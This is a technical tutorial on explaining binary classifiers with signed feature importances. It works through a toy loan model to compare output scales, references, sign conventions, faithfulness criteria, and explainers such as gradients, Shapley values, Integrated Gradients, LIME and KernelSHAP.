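# Explaining a Binary Classifier with Signed Feature Importances, and Judging Whether the Explanation Is Good

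## The classifier, the explainer, the importance vector and the quality score

Feature attribution assigns each input of a machine learning model a number for its importance to one prediction. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, each fact on the form gets a signed number. The size shows how much that fact mattered, and the sign shows whether it pushed the model towards refusal or away from it. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use such lists of numbers to justify their decisions and to show that they comply with regulation, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. But several procedures produce these lists, they often disagree about the same prediction, and there is no known correct list to check them against.

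The explanations here are local and post-hoc. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* defines a local method as one that explains an individual prediction, and a global method as one that describes how features affect predictions on average. Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, without changing it. The alternative is a model that people can read by design, such as a linear regression with few coefficients or a short decision tree. Molnar admits that the boundary is blurry. In a linear regression, multiplying each feature value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of sharing out credit that most people class as post-hoc.

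### The notation

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the following notation. An input is a vector x = (x₁, …, x_N) of N real-valued features. The model m takes x and returns m(x), which is either 0 or 1. The explainer E takes the input and the model and returns the importance vector e = E(x, m). This vector also has N components, and eᵢ is the signed contribution of feature i to the prediction. The top-n features are the n with the largest importances in absolute value, so a feature with a large negative importance counts as important.

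Most classifiers compute a finer-grained value before they output the hard label, 0 or 1. The Python library scikit-learn's guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* splits classification into a statistical problem, such as estimating the probability of rain tomorrow, and a decision problem, such as choosing whether to take an umbrella. The answer to the statistical problem is the model score. By default, scikit-learn assigns the label 1 when the probability is above 0.5 or, for models that produce a decision score, when that score is above 0. A function that returns only 0 or 1 is flat almost everywhere, so a small change to one feature usually doesn't change the output. Many explainers therefore work on the score.

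### A loan model with three features

Suppose that a lender's model uses three features: debt D, missed payments M and income I. All three are in standard units, so that 0 is the average applicant's value and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Class 1 means refusal. The score is

s = −2.5 + D + 0.5M − I + D·M

and the model refuses when s is above 0. Real explainers mostly face models whose formula is too large to read. This one is small enough to read by design, which makes it possible to check any importance vector against it by hand.

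The score s is the log-odds of class 1, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of class 1. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), converts log-odds back to probability. Google's *Logistic regression* course page gives this formula and a conversion table. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, so "s above 0" and "p above 0.5" are the same rule.

The decision to explain is for the applicant (2, 1, −1), who has high debt, more missed payments than average and a low income. The formula gives −2.5 + 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3, so the model refuses the applicant. An explanation needs a reference to compare the applicant with, which here is the average applicant, (0, 0, 0), whose score is −2.5. Six mixtures take some values from the applicant and the rest from the reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the model's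 output on such a mixture the single-reference value of the set of features kept from the applicant. With three features there are 2³ = 8 such sets, including the full set, which gives the applicant, and the empty set, which gives the reference.

| Kept from the applicant | Input (D, M, I) | Log-odds s | Probability p | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | −2.5 | 0.076 | 0 |
| D | (2, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0 |
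| M | (0, 1, 0) | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| I | (0, 0, −1) | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0 |
| D, M | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| D, I | (2, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 |
| M, I | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| all | (2, 1, −1) | 3 | 0.953 | 1 |

The importance of income depends on the scale used to measure it. Replacing the average income with the applicant's adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, whatever the other two features are. The same change raises the probability by 0.11 if the other two features are average, 0.15 if only the missed payments are the applicant's, 0.24 if only the debt is, and 0.07 if both are. The last increase is the smallest because the probability is already close to 1. The hard label changes in only one of these four cases, from row D to row D, I of the table.

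The threshold is a separate choice from the score. Another scikit-learn example, *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*, fits a logistic regression to a diabetes dataset of 768 people, then finds the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, which weighs both classes equally. That threshold is about 0.32 on average instead of 0.5, and the fitted coefficients stay the same. If the lender adopted 0.32, row D, at 0.378, would become a refusal, but the columns for s and p would not change.

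Unlike the effect of income, the effects of debt and missed payments depend on each other, because of the term D·M. The applicant's debt adds 2 to the log-odds when missed payments are average and 4 when they are at the applicant's level. For somebody with debt one unit below average, the effect of M is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 per unit, so more missed payments lower the score. That would be a strange lending policy, but trained models do contain such effects, and a global statement like "missed payments raise the risk of refusal" would hide this one.

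### Why one prediction has several explanations

The table supports two different importance vectors. Replacing the average applicant's values with the real applicant's, one feature at a time, raises the log-odds by 2 for debt, 0.5 for missed payments and 1 for income. Replacing the real applicant's values with the average ones, again one feature at a time, lowers the log-odds by 4, 2.5 and 1. Income ranks above missed payments in the first vector, (2, 0.5, 1), and below them in the second, (4, 2.5, 1). Both vectors are calculated correctly, but they measure different changes, and the results differ because the D·M term depends on both debt and missed payments.

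The conflict gets worse with a neural network and more features. Rawal and colleagues ran four well-known explainers on a single positive prediction by a network trained on the Pima Indians dataset, a standard set of medical records for predicting diabetes. Their follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), lists the patient's values, including age 37, glucose 154 and body mass index 31.3.

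- Gradients, which takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature, put the diabetes pedigree function first. This is a score for family history, and it pushed towards "diabetic".
- SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put glucose first with a positive sign and gave body mass index a negative one.
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to artificial inputs around the real one, gave glucose and body mass index positive signs and insulin a negative one.
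- Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes on the way from a reference to the input, also made glucose and body mass index positive, but its notable negative feature was blood pressure.

A doctor reading the SHAP output would conclude that the patient's weight counted against the diagnosis, while a colleague reading the LIME output for the same network and patient would conclude that it counted in favor.

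Rawal and colleagues write that explanations can vary because the inputs, the models or the explainers differ. Some of this variation is desirable. Two applicants refused on different grounds should get different vectors, and so should two models that reach the same decisions in different ways. In the diabetes case the input and the model are fixed, so the variation must come from the explainers. Rawal and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which is that many explainers query the model on off-manifold inputs, artificial inputs unlike anything in the real data. The mixtures in the loan table may well be of this kind, since perhaps nobody with debt two standard deviations above average has ever applied with an average payment record. The model still returns a score for such a person, but training has done little to make that score sensible.

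The importance vector can change between runs even when the classifier, the explainer and the input are fixed. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, "Alice", whom a credit model refuses with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as her top three features. A second run on the same model and input gives savings, checking account status and credit history. The runs differ because SHAP relies on sampling. The underlying dataset, German Credit, has 16 features and hence 65,536 possible mixtures. The main SHAP variant in the study evaluates at most 1,024 of them and fills in the missing values from 100 sampled records.

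Alice's case is fairly extreme. For the same type of network on German Credit, the leading feature stayed first in roughly 96 to 97 percent of runs. On the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, two runs with randomly drawn records produced different leading features in 42.9 percent of comparisons. The loan model above avoids this problem only because eight rows are few enough to compute in full.

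### Attribution and causes in the world

An importance vector describes a prediction, not the world. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis. Attribution divides one prediction among the features, relative to some reference. Causal analysis estimates what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature. Attributions can show this only under assumptions about how the data arose, and papers rarely state those assumptions. In the loan model, entering an average income on the form would lower the score by 1. Actually earning more would probably also change the applicant's debts and payment record, and the formula doesn't model those effects.

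Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have an example in which the causal reading is plainly absurd. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and on noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast does not affect who has it. Yet when Martin and Haufe compute Shapley values for predicting Y from C and G, a high carbohydrate intake gets a negative value, which wrongly suggests that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

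A high reading can come from a large breakfast instead of diabetes. With the example's numbers (the noise has a standard deviation of 10), a reading of 130 after an average breakfast of C = 60 leaves about a 21 percent chance of diabetes. After a breakfast of C = 100, the same reading is close to what a healthy person would show, and the chance drops below 0.1 percent. A good predictor should therefore lower its estimate when C is high. The negative sign correctly describes how the predictor uses C, but it would be wrong to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

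Martin and Haufe draw the harsher conclusion that attribution without causal knowledge is unsuitable both for checking models and for scientific discovery, and they propose a variant of Shapley values that gives the carbohydrates no importance. Their argument seems strong for discovery but weaker for describing what a given classifier does with its inputs. A classifier trained on these data would very likely use the carbohydrates in just this way, and a vector that gave them zero importance would conceal that.

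### The quality score

A quality score provides a way to rank four conflicting vectors for one patient. Rawal and colleagues write the quality of a single explanation as q = q_X(x, m, e), a number between 0 and 1, where higher is better and X is the dataset of inputs. Many earlier papers call this number fidelity or faithfulness. The dataset score Q(X, m, E) averages q over all inputs in X to rate an explainer on a given model.

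The quality score q does not depend on the true answer, such as whether the patient has diabetes or whether the applicant would have repaid, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can score 1. Because q takes the model m as an argument, the same importance vector can be good for one model and bad for another that returns the same label.

The notation leaves open how to compute q, and researchers have evaluated explainers loosely. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that propose new explainers, in which one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evaluation and one in seven ran a user study. One could compare e with a ground-truth explanation e*, a vector known to be correct, but more than one vector can be correct even when the model is fully known. We know every coefficient of the loan model, yet (2, 0.5, 1) and (4, 2.5, 1) are both accurate accounts of how debt, missed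 payments and income moved the score.

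## Choosing the output and the reference, and reading the signs

Each entry of the vector (4, 2.5, 1) is the fall in the refused applicant's log-odds when we replace one feature with the average applicant's value and keep the other two unchanged. The same three replacements give different numbers on the other two scales.

| Feature set to its average | Drop in log-odds | Drop in probability | Drop in hard label |
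|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 0.684 | 1 |
| M | 2.5 | 0.330 | 0 |
| I | 1 | 0.072 | 0 |

Whoever runs the explainer first has to choose which of the classifier's output columns to explain. They also have to decide which class each sign points towards and whom to compare the applicant with.

### Log-odds, probability or hard label

In the hard-label column, missed payments and income have zero importance, because the lender would still refuse the applicant if only one of them were average. If both were average, the score would be −0.5 and the lender would approve. The two features matter jointly, but replacing them one at a time cannot show this on the hard-label scale.

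Hard labels also make importances change abruptly. If the applicant's income were −0.6, setting missed payments to their average would leave a score of 0.1, still a refusal, so missed payments would get an importance of 0. If income were −0.4, the score would be −0.1, an approval, and the importance would be 1.

All three features still appear in the probability column, but income makes up 7 percent of the column's total, compared with 13 percent in the log-odds column. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.045 at the applicant's 0.953. Replacing income takes the log-odds from 3 to 2, where the sigmoid is fairly flat, while replacing debt takes them from 3 to −1, across the steep middle. For an applicant with log-odds of 7, the same low income would still add 1 to the log-odds but less than 0.002 to the probability.

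*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) calls this effect compression. For models that return only probabilities, it remedies the effect by converting the probabilities that SHAP has already collected into log-odds, which requires no further queries to the model. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so the method first clips extreme probabilities. In the paper's text examples, the ranking of words stayed the same for clipping thresholds between 0.00001 and 0.001.

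Log-odds are not always the right choice. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) argues that the explained output should match the model's use, so a bank should explain the probability if it estimates default rates and the accept/reject decision if it screens applications. Explaining the probability seems sound in the first case, since a bank that only needs the default rate has little reason to care about a difference of 0.002. Explaining the decision is harder to accept, given the zeros and jumps above, and Kumar and Chandran themselves show that such an explanation is discontinuous at the threshold. Log-odds look like the safer default for explaining a refusal, although *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that probabilities are often more useful for communicating findings.

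### Contribution and slope

Income has a coefficient of −1 in the loan model, but its importance in the vector is +1. Both signs are correct. The coefficient is a slope, so its negative sign means the refusal score would fall if the applicant's income rose. The importance is a contribution, which measures how the applicant's actual income moved the score compared with an average income. This applicant's income is one unit below average, so its contribution is (−1) × (−1 − 0) = +1.

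For log-odds that are linear in independent features, Kumar and Chandran derive a Shapley value of βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) for each feature, where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its mean. A positive contribution can therefore come from an above-average value of a feature with a positive coefficient or a below-average value of one with a negative coefficient.

One misreading that Sarpong and Commey have seen in published applied papers is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's importance. In the loan model, debt has an importance of +4, but one more unit of debt would add only 2 to the applicant's score. Income has an importance of +1, but one more unit of income would subtract 1 from the score.

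*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two refused applicants with similar Shapley values, one of whom needs to lower the leading feature to get approved while the other needs to raise it. The paper therefore adds a second vector of "derived trends", with +1 where the applicant's value is below the comparison group's average and −1 where it is above. For the loan applicant, compared with the average one, the trends are (−1, −1, +1), meaning less debt, fewer missed payments and more income. Integrated Gradients multiplies the difference from the reference by an averaged slope, and *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends reading these two factors separately, because their product loses the information in their signs.

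Plotting contributions for many people does not reliably recover the slope either. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows a model of chronic heart disease in which the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients. But for one of these patients, increasing age and nothing else lowered the predicted risk, whereas a doctor would naturally conclude from the SHAP values that it would rise. The SHAP values of the other features may also change with age. For example, chest pain during exercise might raise the predicted risk only in patients of a certain age.

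This cannot happen in an additive model, whose score is a sum of functions of one feature each. In such a model, the plotted SHAP values match the change in the prediction exactly, up to a constant. In other models, a feature may have no single direction. *φ-Table* (2025) reports features with high SHAP importance whose overall direction is weak or unstable, in both real and synthetic data.

### Towards which class

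So far, a positive sign has meant a push towards refusal. The log-odds of approval are −s and its probability is 1 − p, so if we explain approval instead, (4, 2.5, 1) becomes (−4, −2.5, −1), and the slopes change sign too.

Explanations commonly target either the same class every time, usually class 1, or whichever class the model predicted, as *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* does. These two conventions agree for every refused applicant and give opposite signs for every approved one.

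An approved applicant has average debt, average missed payments, an income of 1 and a score of −3.5. Income contributes −1 towards refusal, and therefore +1 towards the predicted class, approval. If a dataset records two such applicants, one under each convention, the average importance of income is 0, even though income had the same effect on both.

Even when applied consistently, the two conventions produce averages with different meanings. If importances are signed towards refusal, the average importance of income for this applicant and the refused one is 0, because the contributions of the high income and the low one cancel out. If they are signed towards the predicted class, the average is 1, because income supported the model's decision both times. Either average can be useful, but readers can't tell from the number alone which one they have.

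### How the reference changes a sign

Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with somebody in a worse position, with debt 1, missed payments 2 and income −2. This person scores 3.5 and is also refused. Replacing the applicant's values with this person's, one at a time, gives scores of 1, 5.5 and 4 instead of the applicant's 3, so the contributions are (2, −2.5, −1). The model and the applicant are the same as before, but missed payments and income have switched sign because the applicant does better than this reference on both.

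A feature that already equals its reference gets zero importance, however much the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half when the reference is (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 when the reference is (1, 0).

Many explainers compare the input with a set of references and average the results. Albini and colleagues give the example of a refused applicant for whom one feature seems to protect against refusal when the references are the entire training set, but contributes to the refusal when the references are similar people whom the model approved.

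When several references are averaged, the sign of a feature's contribution can also depend on the output scale. This can't happen with a single reference, because the sigmoid is increasing, so replacing a feature moves the log-odds and the probability in the same direction. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds, and considers a case where the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance. Suppose an applicant's own log-odds are 1.5, and replacing one feature with the values of two reference people gives 0 and 4. The average is 2, so the feature contributes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. In probabilities, the two results are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741. The applicant's own probability is 0.818, so on this scale the feature contributes +0.077.

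Kumar and Chandran estimated how often such conflicts arise by simulating a million cases from a model with two independent features. They set the average log-odds to 1 and gave the features' contributions to the log-odds standard deviations of 2 and 1. Shapley values for log-odds disagreed in sign with those for probability in 10.7 percent of cases, and with those for the accept/reject decision in 23.9 percent. The most important feature differed in 5.5 and 10.8 percent of cases, respectively. When the standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.01, the signs for log-odds and probability disagreed in only 0.23 percent of cases, because the sigmoid is almost straight over such a short range.

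Morasso and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the reference, which is to take the nearest point where the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5, provided that this point lies within the range of the data. With this reference, all attributions in their synthetic examples were positive. For a linear score s with coefficients wᵢ, this happens because the nearest such point lies in the direction of the coefficients. The contribution of feature i is then s·wᵢ² / Σwⱼ², which cannot be negative for a refused applicant. Such attributions can therefore never show that a feature counted in the applicant's favor, which a loan officer may well want to know.

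### Qualitative faithfulness

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, formally define when a sign is right. An attribution method is locally qualitatively faithful if, for every input and every class, there is some distance ε within which each feature's sign matches the direction of its effect. If a feature's number is positive, the probability of the class must be higher than at the input for every larger value of that feature within ε, and lower for every smaller value, with the other features fixed. If the number is negative, the reverse must be true. The global version requires this across the feature's whole range. A stronger variant also requires that a feature with a number of zero has no effect.

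The global version cannot hold for some classifiers. Potyka and colleagues use a classifier with one feature and the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x²)), which is high for values far from 0 in either direction. The probability is 0.56 at x = −0.5, falls to 0.5 at x = 0 and rises to 0.73 at x = 1, so neither a positive nor a negative sign at −0.5 is right for the whole range. The local version still holds, but the size of the changes it covers depends on the input. A negative sign is right for any change smaller than 1 at x = −0.5, but only for changes smaller than 0.1 at x = −0.05. Health risks often have this shape. For example, both very low and very high blood pressure can be warning signs.

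Potyka and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that no method can be globally faithful to a non-monotonic classifier. The loan model is non-monotonic by their definition, because the effect of missed payments changes sign when debt is low. But for any one applicant, the score is a straight line in missed payments, so the sign of that applicant's slope is right over the whole range. Global faithfulness becomes impossible when the probability changes direction as a single feature varies.

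They also prove that the gradient, the vector of slopes, is locally faithful for every differentiable classifier, and that any other locally faithful method must agree with its signs wherever both values are nonzero. The contributions (4, 2.5, 1) fail this standard because income's contribution is +1 but its slope is −1. The definition really tests slopes, so income passes if we divide its contribution by its difference from the reference, which gives +1 / −1 = −1.

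Potyka and colleagues equate their condition with Demand Monotonicity, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states that requirement differently. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's attribution should never fall either. Income lowers the refusal score, so its attribution should fall as income rises. It does, from +1 at an income of −1 to 0 at the average and −1 at an income of 1. So contributions can satisfy Demand Monotonicity and still fail qualitative faithfulness.

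Potyka and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three datasets and checked whether explainers ranked the features in the same order as the model's coefficients. The gradient's rank correlation with the coefficients was 1. SHAP's was 0.166 on diabetes records, −0.073 on banknotes and 0.272 on breast cancer data, and they concluded that Shapley scores can be highly misleading for continuous features. But SHAP estimates contributions, and even exact contributions, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), would often rank features differently from the coefficients βᵢ. The low correlations seem mostly to show that the two quantities differ, and are weak evidence that SHAP estimated contributions badly.

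Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026) that even a correct gradient at one point gives no information about predictions elsewhere unless there is a bound on how steep and how curved the model is.

### What to record with the vector

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. The first item covers the model and the exact output, including the class. The second covers what counts as a feature and whether the numbers are signed, absolute or rescaled. The third covers the reference. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library that scores explanations, list whether attributions are signed and how they are normalized among the settings that usually change evaluation results significantly. With absolute values, the vector (2, −2.5, −1) from the second reference becomes (2, 2.5, 1). Missed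 payments still rank first, but a reader would no longer know that they counted against refusal.

The checklist's first three items leave out whether the numbers are slopes or contributions, so the record needs an entry for that. It should also give the difference from the reference, which shows whether a contribution came from a high value or a low one. For the loan applicant, a full record might look like this:

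| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Importance vector (D, M, I) | (4, 2.5, 1) |
| Output explained | Log-odds |
| Class | Refusal, for all applicants |
| Reference | The average applicant, (0, 0, 0) |
| Meaning of each number | Contribution: the drop in log-odds when that feature alone takes its reference value |
| Applicant minus reference | (2, 1, −1) |
| Display | Signed, without rescaling |

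## Computing the importance vector

The loan applicant's contributions, (4, 2.5, 1), add up to 7.5, but the applicant's log-odds of 3 are only 5.5 above the average applicant's −2.5. The extra 2 comes from the term D·M, which adds 2 to this applicant's log-odds and becomes 0 if either debt or missed payments is replaced by its average. Replacing one feature at a time therefore counts the same 2 points in both features' contributions. The common explainers differ largely in how they handle such shared terms.

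### Slopes, and slopes times differences

The gradient explainer returns the slope of the score with respect to each feature at the explained input:

eᵢ = ∂s/∂xᵢ

In the loan model, the slopes are 1 + M for debt, 0.5 + D for missed payments and −1 for income. At the applicant's values, this gives (2, 2.5, −1).

Slope-based explainers need less computation than any other family. For a neural network, a single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all N slopes. Somebody who can only query the model can move each feature slightly and divide the change in score by the step size, which takes N + 1 queries, or four for the loan model. Neither approach works for decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and is flat in between. Neural networks have a milder form of the same problem. Sarpong and Commey point out that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still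 have a slope near zero if the score is flat at the explained input.

Multiplying each slope by the difference from the reference r turns it into an estimated contribution:

eᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂s/∂xᵢ

For the applicant, this gives 2 × 2, 1 × 2.5 and (−1) × (−1), or (4, 2.5, 1). Replacing features one at a time, a method known as occlusion, gives the same vector, but only because the loan score is linear in each feature when the other two are fixed. For the probability, which is not linear, slope times difference gives (0.181, 0.113, 0.045). These values are smaller than the drops of 0.684, 0.330 and 0.072 from replacing each feature, because the sigmoid is so flat at the applicant's probability of 0.953.

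Many explainers are designed for completeness, meaning the importances add up to s(x) − s(r). Slope times difference is guaranteed to be complete only if the score is linear.

### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Explainers treat the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. They need a value function v(S), which gives the output when only the features in the set S are present. The eight rows of the loan table contain the whole value function when the average applicant is the single reference.

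The Shapley value of feature i is

eᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the gain from adding feature i to S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if we add all the features in random order. For debt, the calculation is as follows.

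| Already present | Score without the applicant's debt | Score with it | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| M | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1/6 |
| I | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/6 |
| M, I | −1 | 3 | 4 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum for debt is 3. Missed payments gain 0.5 if they come before debt and 2.5 if they come after, which averages 1.5. Income always gains 1. The vector is (3, 1.5, 1), which adds up to 5.5.

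Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. The loan model shows why only one set of shares satisfies them. Its log-odds are −2.5, plus 2 if the applicant's debt is present, plus 0.5 for missed payments, plus 1 for income, plus another 2 if debt and missed payments are both present. The amounts 2, 0.5 and 1 each depend on a single feature, which gets the whole amount. The additional 2 depends on debt and missed payments interchangeably, so each gets 1. Debt therefore gets 2 + 1 = 3, missed payments get 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and income gets 1.

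The same calculation works on the other columns of the table. On the probability scale, the Shapley values are (0.529, 0.223, 0.125), which add up to the rise from 0.076 to 0.953. On the hard-label scale, they are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Income ties with missed payments on this scale because either one, combined with the high debt, is enough to cause a refusal. One-at-a-time replacement gave both zero here, so Shapley values fix that defect.

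The drawback is that exact calculation needs queries for all 2ᴺ sets, more than a billion for 30 features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient exact method that works for every model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

One way to avoid this is to average the gains over randomly drawn orders. The gain from debt is 2 in half of all orders and 4 in the other half, so 100 random orders would estimate its Shapley value of 3 with a standard error of 0.1. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of exponentially with the number of features.

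### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients starts at the reference and moves in a straight line to the explained input, averaging the slopes along the way:

eᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. At the point α, debt is 2α and missed payments are α. The slope for debt is therefore 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the difference in debt of 2 gives 3. The slope for missed payments is 0.5 + 2α, which also averages 1.5, and multiplying by the difference of 1 gives 1.5. Income again gets 1. The resulting vector, (3, 1.5, 1), equals the Shapley vector.

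Each random order used to compute the Shapley value is also a route from the reference to the applicant that changes one feature at a time. If debt changes first, the shared 2 points go to missed payments, and the vector is (2, 2.5, 1). If missed payments change first, the points go to debt, and the vector is (4, 0.5, 1). Shapley values average over the orders, while Integrated Gradients moves all the features together. Both methods split a product of two or more features, such as D·M, equally among them, as long as each feature appears only to the first power.

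Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ when features interact in a more complicated way. Take the score x₁²·x₂, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The score is 0 unless both features are present, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, because the slope in x₁ along the diagonal is twice the slope in x₂. The sigmoid causes a similar disagreement in the loan model. On the probability scale, Integrated Gradients gives (0.478, 0.239, 0.159), while the Shapley values are (0.529, 0.223, 0.125). If the features don't interact, the two methods agree, however nonlinear the score is in each feature.

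Programs approximate the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps according to Sarpong and Commey, and each step takes one gradient calculation. Integrated Gradients is complete for any differentiable score, up to the error of that sum. It is useless for hard labels because their slopes are zero everywhere except at the threshold.

### Sampling around the applicant and fitting a line

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the slopes at the resulting points:

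eᵢ = average of ∂s/∂xᵢ (x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise

In the loan model, noise moves the slope for debt, 1 + M, above 2 as often as below it, so the average stays at 2. The full result is again (2, 2.5, −1). Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with the absolute values of the slopes, which would turn income's −1 into +1. They show that averaging the signed slopes gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and that averaging their absolute values does not.

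LIME uses the model's outputs around the input being explained, instead of its gradients. It generates artificial inputs, queries the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs near the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

In the simplest version, the artificial inputs are Gaussian samples centred on the applicant. Write a sample as (2 + a, 1 + b, −1 + c), where a, b and c are independent noise with mean zero. Its score is

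s = 3 + 2a + 2.5b − c + ab

The product ab is the only term a linear function can't reproduce. It is uncorrelated with a, b and c, since for any given a, positive and negative values of b cancel. With enough samples, a least-squares fit therefore leaves ab as unexplained error and returns the gradient, (2, 2.5, −1), as its coefficients. This holds for any noise width.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a linear fit to Gaussian samples and SmoothGrad give the same expected result for any function, if both use the same noise. That result is the average slope over the neighbourhood, which for a curved score can be far from the slope at the centre. For example, the score x³ has a slope of 0 at x = 0, but both methods return 3 on average when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

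Unlike this simple version, the LIME software gives its linear model binary inputs, which record whether each feature is kept or changed. For tabular data, the software by default divides each continuous feature into quartiles, and the binary input records whether a sample falls into the same quartile as the explained input. A coefficient then describes the effect of being in, say, the top quarter for debt, which is neither a slope nor a contribution relative to the average applicant. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, object that a function of zeros and ones cannot properly approximate a function of continuous features. They add that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations don't check the fit on held-out samples, so LIME can overfit when it uses few samples.

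Fitting a line to the eight rows of the loan table shows the effect of binary inputs. If a row's weight halves for each feature replaced by its average, the fit gives (3.33, 1.83, 1). If all rows have equal weight, it gives (3, 1.5, 1), and as the weight concentrates on the applicant's own row, it approaches (4, 2.5, 1). The choice of weights therefore determines how much of the shared 2 points LIME counts twice.

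KernelSHAP, the best-known general method for estimating Shapley values, is also a weighted linear fit to on/off mixtures. It differs from LIME in its weights, which for a mixture with k of the N features present are

(N − 1) / [C(N, k) · k · (N − k)]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of N. The formula is infinite for k = 0 and k = N, so the method forces the line to pass exactly through the reference and the explained input. With three features, the other six mixtures all have the weight 1/3, and the best fit is (3, 1.5, 1). With more features, mixtures that are nearly empty or nearly full count the most. Sarpong and Commey cite the proof that fitting all 2ᴺ mixtures returns the exact Shapley values. In practice the software samples far fewer, and its results can therefore change between runs, as they did for Alice's loan refusal.

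### What takes the place of an absent feature

A single average applicant is only one way to define v(S). SHAP software usually compares the input with many people from the dataset, and there are two ways to do so. The marginal version, also called interventional, keeps the features in S, fills in the others from randomly chosen people and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over people who resemble the applicant on the features in S:

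marginal: v(S) = E[s(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[s(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal and conditional Shapley values agree if the features are independent. Suppose that debt and missed payments follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and that income is independent of both. The marginal Shapley values for the applicant's log-odds are then (2.75, 1.25, 1), and the conditional ones are (3.5, 0.5, 1). Both add up to 5, because D·M now averages 0.5 over the population, which raises the average score to −2. People with a debt of 2 have missed payments of 1 on average, which is this applicant's value. In the conditional version, the missed payments therefore add nothing once we know the debt, and most of their credit goes to debt.

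The difference is clearer for a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the score is D, and the data contain a second column that copies D but that the model never reads. For D = 2, the marginal values are 2 and 0, while the conditional values are 1 and 1, because either column is enough to determine the debt. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states the general rule that a feature with no effect on the output is certain to get zero only in the marginal version.

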